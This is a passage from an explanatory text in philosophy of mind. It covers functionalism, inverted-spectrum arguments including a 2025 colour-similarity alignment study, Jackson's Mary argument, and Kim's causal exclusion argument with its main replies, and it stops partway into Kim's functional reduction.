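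Harrison targets a possibility that lopsidedness does not exclude. Invert may have a set of qualities that we never experience, related to one another exactly as ours are, rather than our own colour experiences in a different order. Palmer thought that behaviour could never reveal this, because behaviour shows only how a person's experiences are related. *Out of sight but not out of mind (1999)* answers that functionalists already accept such a limit on what outsiders can find out, and that the nature of a colour experience also depends on its relations to things outside the colour space. That may be true, but Invert's experiences could have the same outside relations.

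### Matching colours without using their names

Researchers have recently tested how much the relations between colours reveal. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my “red” your “red”?*, recruited 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people online. (The colour-blind participants identified themselves, and the researchers checked them with a modified version of the standard dot-pattern test.) Participants judged how different pairs of colours looked. There were 93 colours, which make 4,371 pairs if each colour is also paired with itself, and nobody judged more than 162 pairs. The researchers therefore pooled people's answers:

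1. They drew two separate groups of 128 people at random.
2. For each group, they placed the 93 colours in an abstract space so that the distances between them fitted the group's judgements.
3. They removed the labels, and an algorithm matched the points in one space to the points in the other using only the distances within each space.
4. They restored the labels and counted how often a colour had been matched with itself.

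They did this for 20 random pairs of groups in each comparison. The figures are averages.

| Groups compared | Matched with itself | Itself among the best three matches | Itself among the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups with typical vision | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Two colour-blind groups | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| One group of each | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Noise in the data does not explain the failure in the third row, since each kind of group matched others of its own kind well. Reddish and greenish colours lie close together in the colour-blind groups' space and far apart in the other groups' space. An ordinary correlation would have made the two kinds of group look fairly similar, at 0.66, because it starts by pairing one group's red with the other's.

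The successful matches support Hardin, because an algorithm that uses only distances could not tell red from green if the space were symmetrical. Xu and Kanan (2026) show in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* that, on one common geometrical model, nine vivid hues evenly spaced around a circle can be rotated with almost no change in the distances between them, so no method that relies on distances can recover the right match. Giving their algorithm 64 times as many attempts made almost no difference. This problem does not arise for the 93 colours because they vary in lightness and saturation as well as hue.

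Xu and Kanan also used people's judgements of the nine hues to score rearrangements, with 0 meaning that every distance between hues stays the same. Rotating the hues scored 0.26, compared with 0.003 on the geometrical model, so people do not experience these hues as a perfect circle. But the least disruptive large rearrangement of any kind scored only 0.085, so some large rearrangements come fairly close to preserving the distances between these nine hues.

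The experiment does not show that any two people see red alike. If one person in ten had inverted colour experiences, two random groups would contain about the same share of inverted people and would still match. Masafumi Oizumi, one of the researchers, says in the University of Tokyo's *Is my red your red?* (2025) that the study provides no information about differences between individuals. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that comparing individuals would take more than 4,000 judgements from each person. The method could then detect someone who had our colour experiences attached to the wrong objects, because that person's experience of a tomato would match other people's experience of grass.

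People with normal colour vision do differ in smaller ways. In 1968 Leo Hurvich and colleagues asked 50 of them to find the green that looked neither bluish nor yellowish. The choices ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres, and light 15 nanometres to either side of a person's pure green looks distinctly bluish or yellowish to that person. These differences are not a problem for functionalism, because people who differ in this way also sort and describe the lights differently.

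No amount of such data would rule out an Invert whose experiences have different qualities but stand in the same relations. Kawakita and colleagues treat a match as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* applies the method to the language model GPT-4, whose colour judgements match those of people with typical vision but not those of colour-blind people. If a match were sufficient, GPT-4's experience of colour would be closer to that of people with typical vision than a colour-blind person's is, which the researchers do not believe. Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, makes the same point against news reports that the study shows we all see the same colours.

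Similarity judgements may also not measure experience. Kawakita and colleagues acknowledge that people may rely partly on what they know about colours and their names. Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, similarly question what a related study of children reveals about qualia, and show that noisier answers from younger children could explain the apparent changes with age.

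### Shoemaker's compromise

Shoemaker accepted that inversion is possible and tried to save most of functionalism. In his 1982 paper "The Inverted Spectrum" he started from a case of Wittgenstein's in which someone wakes up to find that red things look blue and blue things look red. Nobody finds this case mysterious, because the person notices the change and complains about it. The argument then moves by small steps to two people whose difference nobody can detect:

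1. Someone's colour experiences could switch overnight.
2. That person could then learn to call tomatoes "red" again without hesitation, while remembering that they used to look different.
3. The person could then forget how they used to look, and so behave as if nothing had happened.
4. If someone can be in that condition for part of a life, someone could be in it from birth.

Daniel Dennett questioned the middle step of the argument, the claim that your experiences are still switched once you use colour words as easily as ever and notice nothing odd. Perhaps they switched back as you adapted, or perhaps your memory of how tomatoes used to look is wrong. Shoemaker's story doesn't settle this, and it isn't clear what evidence could.

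If the steps are sound, Shoemaker thought, functionalists should give up defining each single quality and keep a functional account of *similarity* between qualities. Two of your experiences are alike in colour quality, roughly, if having them tends to make you believe that the things you see are alike in colour, and lets you recognise one from having seen the other. The account applies equally to Nonvert and Invert, for whom tomatoes resemble strawberries and differ from limes. It explains what it is for an experience to have some quality or other, since that is a matter of standing in such relations. But it doesn't determine whether the quality is the one Nonvert gets from tomatoes or the one Nonvert gets from grass. (Kim later used inversion to deny that qualia can be functionally defined at all.)

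The compromise leaves a difficulty about comparing different people's experiences, because the test for similarity concerns experiences that one person has, and nobody has both Nonvert's experience and Invert's. On what Shoemaker called the Frege–Schlick view, it makes sense to compare qualia within one person's life but not between people. A functionalist who accepted this view could define qualities by similarity and deny that anything had been left out, because there would be no fact about whether Nonvert and Invert see tomatoes differently. Shoemaker rejected the view because it is strange to say that tomatoes can look different to you from how they looked yesterday but cannot look different to you and to me. If he is right, a full account of red also has to mention something other than a role, and the obvious candidate is the physical state that realises the experience.

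### Inverted Earth

*Inverted Earth* (Block 1990) presents a case that does not depend on memory loss. Inverted Earth is a planet like ours, except that its sky is yellow, its grass is red, and its inhabitants use "red" to mean green and "blue" to mean yellow. Someone fits you with lenses that swap each colour for its opposite and takes you there. The lenses cancel the difference, so the sky looks as it always did, and when the locals call it "blue" you agree.

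At first you are mistaken, because you think that the sky is blue in your own sense of the word. Block argues that after fifty years among the locals, you mean what they mean and your beliefs about colours are true. Yellow skies now reliably cause your visual states, which guide what you do about yellow things. On a long-arm functional theory, which defines states by their links to objects in the world, you are in the state that people on Earth are in when they see yellow. But your brain and the signals reaching it are the same as before, and you have noticed no change. Block concludes that the sky still gives you the experience that people on Earth have when they see blue.

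Short-arm functionalists can accept all of this. They define states by what happens inside the skin, where nothing has changed, so they also conclude that your experience is the same. Block's case therefore gives functionalists a reason to adopt short-arm definitions, but the ordinary inverted spectrum is a problem for those definitions.

The case also threatens *representationalism*, the view that what an experience is like depends entirely on how it represents the world. This view attracts many functionalists because it lets them explain the quality of seeing blue in two stages. They say that the quality consists in representing something as blue, and that a state represents blue because of what normally causes it and what it normally does. But if your experience of the sky comes to represent yellow while its quality stays the same, then its quality does not depend entirely on what it represents.

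Representationalists such as Michael Tye and William Lycan reply that your vision never comes to represent yellow. Your words may change their meaning because you have joined a new community of speakers, but *On the Asymmetry between Twin Earth and Inverted Earth (2018)* argues that your lenses prevent you from seeing the colours of things, however long you wear them. This reply is plausible, but it is hard to combine with the simple theory that a state represents whatever reliably causes it, since yellow things have caused your visual state for fifty years. Bartlett, in *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth*, thinks that this simple theory faces even worse problems than its critics suppose.

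A representationalist can say instead that a visual state represents what human eyes evolved to detect. You would then misperceive the sky's colour for the rest of your life, although everything you said about its colour would be true. The theory also implies that a creature with a brain exactly like yours but a different evolutionary past might have different experiences, or none. Some representationalists accept this implication, but anyone who thinks that experience depends only on what happens in the brain will see it as a reason to reject the theory.

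Shoemaker tried to reconcile representationalism with inversion. On his later view, Nonvert and Invert both see the tomato as red, but their experiences also represent properties for which English has no words. The tomato has one of these properties because of how it affects people like Nonvert, and another because of how it affects people like Invert. *Shoemaker on Qualia, Phenomenal Properties and Spectrum Inversions (2006)* objects that this account does not allow anyone to describe a case of inversion.

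### Mary sees a tomato

In an objection published in 1982, Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, learning about the world from black-and-white books and television. She knows every physical fact about colour vision, including which wavelengths come from a ripe tomato and what they do to the eye and brain. Jackson later made it explicit that she also knows all the functional roles. One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato.

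1. Before her release, Mary knew all the physical and functional facts about seeing red.
2. On her release, she learns something about seeing red, namely what it is like.
3. So there is a fact about seeing red that is neither physical nor functional.

Dennett denied that Mary learns something. He argued that nobody can really imagine knowing *all* the physical facts, and that Mary might have been able to work out what to expect. Many functionalists accept that she learns something but deny that the argument's conclusion follows.

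### New abilities

Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis argued that Mary gains abilities, not information. Once she has seen red, she can remember the experience, imagine it and recognise it when she has it again. On their view, knowing what it is like to see red is having these abilities, just as knowing how to ride a bicycle is being able to ride one. A person can know all the physics of bicycles and be unable to ride one, but we do not infer from this that there are non-physical facts about balance.

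Lewis had a further reason for thinking that Mary's problem was not missing information. Even if there were non-physical facts about experience, and her library included a complete textbook on them, she still wouldn't know what red looks like. Lessons of any sort fail to teach her this, as we should expect if she lacks something that lessons don't convey.

The main objection is that a person can have either the knowledge or the abilities without the other. People can see far more shades than they can remember. In Tye's example, Mary knows what it is like to see a very specific shade of red while she attends to it, but a moment after looking away she can't imagine it accurately, or tell it from the most similar shades if she sees it again. Earl Conee described the reverse case, someone who is good at picturing a shade between two familiar ones but has not yet pictured cherry red. That person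 is able to imagine cherry red but does not yet know what it is like to see it.

Lewis could answer that Mary has some ability while she is looking, such as the ability to hold the shade in mind and compare it with others in view. That seems true, but the ability seems to result from her knowing what the shade is like rather than to be that knowledge. The ability account is probably right about part of what Mary gains and wrong that she gains nothing else.

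### A new concept of an old state

In 1990 Brian Loar offered a reply that accepts that Mary gains knowledge. Someone might have read all about a desert shrub and also have learned to spot "that kind of bush" on walks, without realising that they are the same plant. On finding out, this person gains a new thought about a plant they already knew. Similarly, Mary already had a scientific concept of the state that people are in when they see red. By being in that state herself, she acquires a *phenomenal concept* of it, which she applies by recognising the state from the inside. Her thought "so *this* is what it is like" is new, but it is about the same state that her textbooks describe.

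This reply must answer the objection about after-images that worried Smart. When two concepts pick out one thing, they usually do so by different features. People once picked out Venus both as a bright object in the evening and as a bright object in the morning. If Mary's new concept picks out her brain state by how it feels, that feel seems to be an extra, non-physical feature. Loar denied that the concept picks out the state through any such feature. He held that a phenomenal concept refers to the state directly, because using the concept involves having the experience or imagining it.

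Chalmers raised the main difficulty as a dilemma about a functional duplicate of Mary who feels nothing. If the duplicate has the kind of concept that Loar describes, having the concept cannot explain what Mary learns, since the duplicate learns nothing about what red is like. If she lacks it, the concept involves something that the functional facts do not obviously settle, and it is as puzzling as the experience it was supposed to explain. Loar's defenders can reply that there could not be such a duplicate, and that we seem able to imagine one only because our phenomenal and scientific concepts are so different. This reply is consistent, but it will persuade only those who already have other reasons to think that experiences are functional or physical states.

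Psychofunctionalists can use Loar's reply, but analytic functionalists cannot. The reply requires the concept of an experience to be independent of the experience's functional role, so that Mary can know the role and still lack the concept. Psychofunctionalists can accept this because they treat the identity of an experience with a functional state as a scientific discovery. Analytic functionalists hold that the role gives the meaning of the word, so a Mary who knew all the roles would already understand what "seeing red" means. Lewis, as an analytic functionalist, is therefore left with little for her to learn except abilities.

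## If the brain does all the causing, what is left for the mind to do?

Functionalists define pain partly by its effects, so it would be a serious problem for them if pain had none. Jaegwon Kim argued that most of them are committed to saying that it has none. His *exclusion argument* starts from the thought that if events in your nerves and muscles are enough to make you wince, your pain does not help cause the wince. Kim directed the argument at all nonreductive physicalists, most of whom are role functionalists.

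Few philosophers are willing to deny that mental states have effects, and Fodor thought that losing mental causation would be "the end of the world". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* gives some of the reasons. A student may want both to impress the teacher and to know the answer, yet ask a question only because they want to know. That "because" is hard to make sense of unless desires can be causes. People would also not be responsible for their actions if their decisions had no effects.

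### Kim's argument

Kim set out the argument in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998) and revised it in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005). It uses six claims, which seem plausible taken one at a time:

- **Supervenience.** Whenever a creature has a mental property, it has some physical property that is sufficient for it.
- **Closure.** If a physical event has a cause at a given time, it has a sufficient physical cause at that time.
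- **Irreducibility.** Mental properties are not identical with physical properties.
- **Exclusion.** No event has more than one sufficient cause at a given time, unless it is genuinely *overdetermined*. An overdetermined event has independent causes that would each have been enough, as when two bullets strike a man's heart at once.
- **No systematic overdetermination.** The effects of mental states are not regularly like that man's death.
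- **Efficacy.** Mental events sometimes cause other events.

Despite its name, closure allows a physical event to have a nonphysical cause as well as a physical one. Its defenders appeal to conservation laws. Descartes thought that a mind could change the direction of a moving body without changing its speed, but Leibniz held that this would violate the conservation of momentum. His objection doesn't settle the matter, because momentum is conserved only in a system that nothing outside it affects. Neuroscience provides better evidence, since researchers have traced a wide range of behaviour to processes in nerves and muscles without finding a gap that something nonphysical had to fill.

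Kim draws the problem as a square. At the top, an arrow runs from one mental state, M, to another, M\*. Below each is the physical state on which it depends, P under M and P\* under M\*, and an arrow runs from P to P\*. The vertical lines stand for dependence, not causation, since M and P occur at the same time.

Let M be the pain in your stubbed toe and M\* the worry that you have broken it. In the reconstruction by Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *The “Supervenience Argument”*, slightly adapted here, the reasoning goes like this:

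1. Suppose that M causes M\*.
2. M\* depends on a physical state, P\*, that is sufficient for it (Supervenience).
3. So M can bring about M\* only by bringing about P\*.
4. M also depends on a physical state, P, that is sufficient for it (Supervenience).
5. P is sufficient for M, and M is sufficient for P\*, so P is a cause of P\*.
6. M is not identical with P (Irreducibility).
7. M and P do not overdetermine P\*, because P could not have occurred without M, whereas either bullet could have been fired without the other.
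8. So M and P cannot both cause P\* (Exclusion).
9. If we kept M and struck out P, P\* would still need some physical cause, and we would face the same choice again (Closure). So the cause is P.
10. So M does not cause P\*, and therefore does not cause M\* either.

Lewis's picture made of dots makes step 3 easier to accept. You can only make the picture more cluttered by changing the dots, and Kim thought that, in the same way, you can only bring about a worry by bringing about the brain state it depends on.

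The 2005 book also gives a shorter version of the argument, which skips steps 4 and 5 and uses Closure to supply a physical cause of P\* directly. This version doesn't assume that this cause is the state on which M depends.

M could be any mental state, so the argument implies that no mental state causes anything. This contradicts Efficacy, so at least one of the claims must be false.

| Claim given up | Resulting position |
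|---|---|
| Efficacy | *Epiphenomenalism*: mental states are by-products that cause nothing |
| Closure | Dualism, with minds that intervene in the physical world |
| Irreducibility | Reductive physicalism |
| No systematic overdetermination | Every voluntary movement has two independent causes |
| Exclusion | *Compatibilism*: mental and physical causes do not compete |

Someone could also give up Supervenience, but no physicalist would. Kim thought that the claim to give up was Irreducibility.

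### Who has to worry about a wince?

A wince is a movement of the face, so the argument can start at step 3 with the wince as P\*. You stub your toe, C-fibres fire, signals reach your facial muscles, and they contract. By Closure, some physical chain like this is enough for the wince.

Role functionalists distinguish being in pain from having C-fibres that fire, so they have two candidates for the cause of the wince, and Exclusion allows only one. For realiser functionalists such as Lewis, "pain" and "C-fibre firing" name the same cause, just as "Ann" and "the driver" name the same person if Ann was driving, so there is no conflict with Exclusion.

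A role functionalist might try to avoid this problem by appealing to token physicalism. If your pain this morning was one particular firing of C-fibres, there was only one event, even though "pain" and "C-fibre firing" name different properties. Kim rejects this reply because he takes an event to be an object's having a property at a time, so different properties make different events. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri object that a nonreductive physicalist has no reason to accept this account of events, and that assuming it comes close to assuming that nonreductive physicalism is false.

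They are right that it's a substantial assumption, but rejecting it only moves the problem from events to their properties. *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?* (Block 2003) uses Fred Dretske's example of a singer who breaks a glass by shrieking "Peace and quiet". The shriek is a single event, and it breaks the glass because of its pitch and loudness, not because of what the words mean. So we can still ask whether the event in your nervous system made you wince because it was a pain or only because it was a firing of C-fibres.

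### Two causes that are not like two bullets

Karen Bennett replied in *Why the exclusion problem seems intractable* (2003) that an effect can have both a mental and a physical cause without being overdetermined. Other philosophers prefer to call such an effect harmlessly overdetermined, which Bennett treats as a difference in wording. The reply needs an argument for why two distinct causes do not compete.

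Bennett (2007), in *Exclusion Again*, supplies one by asking what overdetermination requires. Two causes overdetermine an effect only if both of these are true:

- if the first had occurred without the second, the effect would still have occurred;
- if the second had occurred without the first, the effect would still have occurred.

Both are true of two marksmen who hit the same victim, but false of two people who lift a piano that neither could lift alone.

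Now suppose that you touch a hot stove and pull your hand away. The pain and the firing of your C-fibres pass the test for overdetermination only if it is non-trivially true that you would still have pulled your hand away if the C-fibres had fired without any pain. How we assess this conditional depends on how much we include in the physical cause. If we include everything that makes the firing a realiser of pain, such as its connections with the rest of the nervous system, the physical cause could not have occurred without pain, and the conditional is at best trivially true. If we include only the firing, it could have occurred without pain, for example in fibres kept in a dish. But those fibres would not be connected to the muscles that move your hand, so the conditional is false. Either way, the pain and the firing fail the test.

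Dualists cannot make this reply. They think a law of nature links the firing to the pain, so for them the smallest change that would remove the pain is a single lapse in that law. Your nerves and muscles would then do what they did before, and by Closure your hand would still move. Bennett concludes that the exclusion problem is much harder for dualists than for nonreductive physicalists.

Kim agreed that pain and its realiser are not like two bullets, because they are not independent. But he concluded that the one exception his principle allows doesn't apply, so only one of them can be the cause. He also argued in 1998 that treating them as independent causes would violate Closure, because if the physical cause had been absent, the mental cause would have produced a physical event on its own.

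Block answers with the story of Cain and Abel. Suppose Cain strangled Abel. If both had spent the previous ten years eating the same kinds of food, but made of different individual molecules, their bodies would have consisted largely of different molecules, and Abel would still have died. So if the actual physical cause had been missing, another physical cause would probably have taken its place, and Closure would have held.

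One might reply to Exclusion that pain is a cause but not a *sufficient* one. *Overdetermination, Causal Exclusion, and the Insufficiency of Mental Causation* defends a similar view, that a mental cause is necessary but not sufficient for its effect, and objects that Bennett never establishes the sufficiency of mental causes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kim sometimes understood his principle more strictly, so that an event with one sufficient cause cannot have any other cause at the same time, even a partial one. The stricter principle rules out this reply, but it needs even more support.

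Kim offered intuition as a reason to believe Exclusion, saying that his argument relied on "a perfectly intuitive" understanding of causation. Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo tested this in three experiments with people who were not philosophers. The participants were willing to count both a multiply realised property and its realisers as causes, and the researchers found little support for Kim's principles. Ordinary opinion can't show that Exclusion is false, but these results weaken Kim's case for it.

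Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson explain differently why mental and physical causes don't compete. On their view, the causal powers of a mental state are some of the powers of its realiser. If Inez García-Johnson wins a race, the García family and the Johnson family have both won it, but the race still has one winner. Similarly, the pain and the firing both cause the wince by exercising the same power. Unlike Bennett's test, this view implies that pain causes things. Bennett (2024), in *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, denies that this makes it a better answer to Kim, because we can defeat an argument that pain causes nothing by finding the fault in it, without also proving that pain causes something.

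### Red and scarlet

In 1992 Stephen Yablo described a pigeon, Sophie, that has learned to peck at red things. She sees a scarlet patch and pecks, and the patch's being scarlet is enough to make her peck. Scarlet is a different property from red, since crimson things are red too. The exclusion argument's reasoning would therefore imply that the patch's redness had nothing to do with the pecking, which is absurd.

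Red is a *determinable*, and scarlet is one of its *determinates*, the more specific ways of being red. Yablo proposed that pain stands to its realisers as red stands to scarlet. His *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* argues that pain may even be a better candidate than its realiser for the cause of a wince, because causes should be *proportional* to their effects, including enough to bring the effect about and nothing unnecessary. Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red things, would also have pecked at a crimson patch, so "scarlet" is needlessly specific as the cause of her pecking. If you would still have winced had your pain occurred in a slightly different pattern of nerve cells, the exact pattern is needlessly specific too.

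Critics object that pain and its realisers are not related as determinable and determinates. *Determination and mental causation* argues that mental and physical properties fail the requirements for this relation on two common accounts of the mind. *Crimson brain, red mind* gives three requirements. One is that determinates of the same determinable exclude each other, so a patch can't be, for example, scarlet and crimson all over. But Horgan thought that one person might realise a single belief in two ways at once. Another requirement is that a determinate can't fall under unrelated determinables, but Block and Fodor allowed that one physical state might realise pain in one creature and hunger in another.

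These are good reasons to doubt that pain is a determinable of brain states, but they don't defend Exclusion as a universal principle, because the pigeon is a counterexample whatever pain turns out to be. To keep the principle, Kim would have to deny that Sophie's patch has two causally relevant properties, and his causal inheritance principle suggests how. If the patch's redness has exactly the causal powers of its scarlet colour, we can say that the patch has one instance of colour, which can be described in two ways. But then a role functionalist can say the same about a particular pain and the neural firing that realises it, unless Kim can explain why the cases differ.

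### Do causal powers drain away?

Block argues that Exclusion threatens more than the mind. Mental properties depend on neurological properties, which depend on biochemical properties, which depend on atomic properties, which depend on the properties of elementary particles. If mental properties have no causal power because they depend on neurological ones, then neurological properties should have none because they depend on biochemical ones, and so on down. Only the properties of basic physics would cause anything.

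The problem could be worse, because physicists have not ruled out that particles have ever smaller parts without end. In that case causal powers would, in Kim's phrase, "drain away into a bottomless pit", and nothing would cause anything. Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer who argues that, since nobody knows whether physics has a bottom level, nobody knows whether cancer has ever killed anyone. The argument is ridiculous, and Block blames the Exclusion principle it relies on.

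Kim had anticipated the objection in 1998 and gave two answers. One is that a person's mental and neurological properties both belong to the *person*, so if mental properties lose their powers to neurological ones, the powers don't pass from people to their cells or molecules. As Block points out, that is true but doesn't help much, since we can also describe a whole person in terms of particle physics. All of Socrates' causal powers could drain into his microphysical properties.

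Kim's other answer is better. Some properties consist in having certain parts arranged in a certain way, as being water consists in being made of H₂O. Such a property is identical with the arrangement, so no causal power can drain from one to the other. It can also have powers that the parts lack, just as a brick can break a window that no single molecule of the brick could. Kim thought that neurological properties are of this kind. Role properties are not, because pain could occur with a different arrangement of parts. So on this account the drainage stops at the neurological level, and only mental properties lose their powers.

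Block replies that many respectable scientific properties are also multiply realisable. One is rigidity, which diamond and glass share. This is Field's example again, and Block no longer thinks Kim can dismiss it as a law about idealised objects. Neurological properties may be multiply realisable too. If a brain were the exact mirror image of yours, molecule for molecule, the same neurological laws would hold inside both brains. But their molecules would be chemically different, so a melatonin pill would affect the two brains differently. The neurological property they share is therefore not identical with either molecular arrangement.

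Kim could split rigidity into diamond-rigidity and glass-rigidity, just as he split pain into human pain and Martian pain. Block sees no reason to do this when rigidity itself appears in a causal law. The objection doesn't show which step of Kim's argument is wrong. But it makes the conclusion much less alarming, because it is enough for pain to be as much a cause as an earthquake or an acid is.

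### Causes that make a difference

Christian List and Peter Menzies offered a more radical reply in 2009. They held that a cause is something that makes a difference to its effect, and that being sufficient for the effect isn't enough. A property F makes a difference to G when both of these hold:

- if F were present, G would be present;
- if F were absent, G would be absent.

We judge each condition by looking at the situations most like the actual one. Let N₁ be the exact pattern of nerve firing that realised your pain when you stubbed your toe, and N₂ a slightly different pattern that would also have realised it.

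| Situation | Pain? | Pattern N₁? | Wince? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Your toe hits the table leg a millimetre to the left, producing N₂ | Yes | No | Yes |
| Your toe misses the table leg | No | No | No |

Pain passes both tests. You wince in the situations where you are in pain, and you don't wince in the nearest one where you aren't. N₁ passes the first test but fails the second, because in the nearest situation without N₁ you have N₂ instead and still wince. So the pain caused the wince and N₁ did not. In this case the pain excludes N₁ as a cause, whereas Kim expected the physical state to exclude the mental one.

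The result depends on which effect we ask about and which physical candidate we choose. If we had asked why one muscle fibre contracted at one particular millisecond, N₁ might have made the difference and the pain might not. "C-fibres fire in some pattern or other" passes both tests just as pain does, since in the nearest situation without any C-fibre firing your toe missed the table leg. So List and Menzies need not say that the wince had no physical cause, but the pain is then not its only cause. Kertész (2019), in *The chances of higher-level causation*, similarly argues that cases in which only the higher-level property is a cause are much rarer than List and Menzies claimed, and that within their own framework causes at two levels can often coexist.

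### Producing and depending

Kim's objection to such accounts is that one thing can depend on another without being its effect. As a car moves, its shadow moves with it. If the shadow had not been at one spot a moment ago, it would not be at the next spot now. But the shadow's earlier position doesn't cause its later one, because the car and the light cause both.

A defender of dependence can add a condition that rules out the shadow as a cause. In Barry Loewer's version, M does not cause an effect if some rival, P, *pre-empts* it, meaning that the effect depends on P and would have followed from P even without M. If a cloud had removed the shadow, the car would still have reached the next spot, so the car pre-empts the shadow. If the firing guarantees the pain, we cannot test the pain in the same way, by removing it and leaving the firing. James Woodward, who defines causes by what would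 happen if someone intervened to change them, concluded that it makes no sense to ask what the pain contributes while holding its physical basis fixed.

Kim's deeper reply was that dependence of any kind is too weak to make the mind an agent, because to act is to *produce* a movement. On the production view, a cause transfers something, such as energy, to its effect through a connecting process. Kim admitted in 2002 that he had been thinking of causation in this way.

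Pain qualifies as a cause more easily if causing is a matter of dependence than if it requires a transfer of energy, as the production view holds. It is easy to believe that a wince depends on a pain. It is much less clear that the property of having some state or other with a certain role could transfer energy to a muscle, whereas nerve fibres plainly can transfer it to other things. But the production view has its own problems. It implies that a gardener's failure to water the plants can't have caused them to die. It also implies that removing an obstacle is not causing, so it may even imply that the nerve signal didn't cause the wince. The energy for a contraction comes from the muscle's own supply, and the signal sets off a process that moves a blocking protein out of the way.

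Bennett argues that adopting the dependence view does not by itself answer Kim. People who think that causation is only dependence still accept that some effects are overdetermined, as when two marksmen in a firing squad each fire a fatal shot, so they have to explain why the pain and the C-fibres are not like the two marksmen. The close tie between a pain and its realiser explains this, and Bennett suspects that it would do so on the production view as well. Yates (2012), in *Functionalism and the Metaphysics of Causal Exclusion*, similarly says that functionalists need an account of causation that lets functional properties inherit efficacy from their realisers, and then need to show that the resulting overdetermination is harmless.

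The first task faces a special difficulty. Sleeping pills have the property of containing something that causes sleep, which Block calls *dormitivity*. It seems odd to say that this property caused you to fall asleep, because its definition already includes the effect. Beebee (2017) develops this kind of worry in *Epiphenomenalism for functionalists*. Causes must be distinct from their effects, and most attempts to solve the exclusion problem assume that mental properties are distinct from what they cause. That assumption is open to question if functionalism is true. A functionalist can reply that pain only *typically* causes wincing, so this pain could have occurred without this wince, and the two events are therefore distinct. That is a reasonable reply about events, but it doesn't settle whether being in pain is the property that made you wince.

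### Which part of the brain state does the work?

In *Strengthening the exclusion argument*, Rellihan (2021) concedes to Kim's critics that a mental state and the physical state on which it depends might both cause the same effect, and so does without Kim's Exclusion principle. The new version, which Rellihan calls the *functional exclusion argument*, applies only to role functionalists.

It relies on Shoemaker's distinction between two sorts of realiser. The *core realiser* of pain is the state that plays the role, such as the firing of C-fibres. The *total realiser* is the core realiser together with everything that enables it to play the role, including the pathways that link the fibres to injured tissue, to worry and to the desire for relief. C-fibres firing in a dish do not amount to pain, so pain depends on the total realiser. But the firing and a working route from the fibres to the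 face are enough for the wince.

1. Suppose that your pain is a sufficient cause of your wince.
2. A mere *part* of the pain's total realiser is also a sufficient cause of the wince.
3. If something is a sufficient cause of an effect, no mere part of it, or of the physical state on which it depends, is also a sufficient cause of that effect.
4. So your pain is not a sufficient cause of your wince, which contradicts the first step.

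The third step rules out causes with parts that contribute nothing to the effect. In an old example, Mr Jones takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Taking the pills while being male is sufficient for not becoming pregnant, but the pills contribute nothing. This principle is weaker than Kim's because it applies to two causes only when one contains the other, or contains part of what the other depends on. It therefore allows two bullets to both cause a man's death.

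The second step corrects an assumption in most replies to Kim. Step 5 of his longer argument, like the square diagram, treats the state on which M depends as the state that causes P\*. *Strengthening the exclusion argument* finds the same assumption in Yablo, Shoemaker, Woodward, and List and Menzies. It also affects Bennett's test, which came out well because C-fibres were assumed to realise pain in the same circumstances in which they move your hand. If Rellihan is right, those circumstances are almost never the same. Suppose that, just as the signal reaches your C-fibres, a surgeon cuts the pathway from them to worry but leaves the route to your face intact. On a strict reading of role functionalism, you are no longer in pain, because nothing in you plays the whole role, but you still wince. The firing can therefore occur without the pain and have the same effect, which makes the pain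 look causally idle, like the car's shadow. So it is possible after all to intervene in a way that removes the pain and keeps the cause.

Functionalists can resist the surgeon's example by relaxing their definition of pain. Lewis thought a state is pain if it *typically* plays the pain role in creatures of your kind, so severing one pathway in one person would not stop that person's state from being pain. The nearest situation in which you feel no pain would then be the one in which your toe misses the table leg, and your wince would depend on your pain again. This is a good answer for someone who thinks causation is dependence, but it does not help with the numbered argument. On the relaxed definition, whether you are in pain depends partly on how other people's nerves work, and their nerves even more obviously play no part in causing your wince.

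Rellihan also argues that this sort of dependence holds too easily to show causation. We could treat your pain and some arbitrary event in a distant galaxy as a single combined state. If your C-fibres had not fired, neither the combined state nor the wince would have occurred, but nobody thinks that the combined state caused the wince. A functionalist can point out that the elements of the pain role regularly occur together, whereas the pain and the distant event do not. That makes pain a useful category for predicting what people will do. But as Block said of pens, a category can support predictions without causing the things predicted.

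The argument depends on a difference between core and total realisers, so it doesn't show that every higher-level property lacks causal power. A vase's fragility has no such division, because it lies in the structure of the glass, and the vase is fragile whether or not anything is about to hit it. The argument should still apply to other properties that consist in playing a part in a larger system, such as being a carburettor. There the conclusion seems harmless, because the device's shape mixes the fuel with the air and the word "carburettor" describes what the device is for. Role functionalists could likewise say that C-fibres cause the wince and the word "pain" describes their job. Most people would find that harder to accept than the claim about carburettors, because they think the hurting made them wince.

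## Can Kim's functional reduction save mental causation, and does it cover experience?

Kim responded to the exclusion argument by giving up the claim that mental properties are irreducible. He then had to explain how pain could reduce to anything physical, since he accepted that it has different realisers in different creatures. Fodor had argued that such variation rules out the bridge laws that Nagel's kind of reduction requires. Kim replaced the bridge laws with definitions and called the result *functional reduction*.

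### From the gene to pain

In *Making Sense of Emergence* (1999), Kim takes the reduction of the gene to DNA as his model. Biologists define a gene by what it does, find what plays that role, and then explain how it does so. Pain would reduce in the same way.

| Step | The gene | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| Define the property by its causal role | To be a gene is to be a mechanism that encodes and transmits genetic information | To be in pain is to be in some state that injury causes and that causes wincing, distress and a desire for relief |
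| Find what plays the role | DNA, at least in organisms on Earth | In humans, C-fibre stimulation (the usual stand-in) |
| Explain how it does so | Molecular biologists explain how DNA stores and passes on the information | Neuroscientists explain how signals get from the injury to the face and the rest of the brain |

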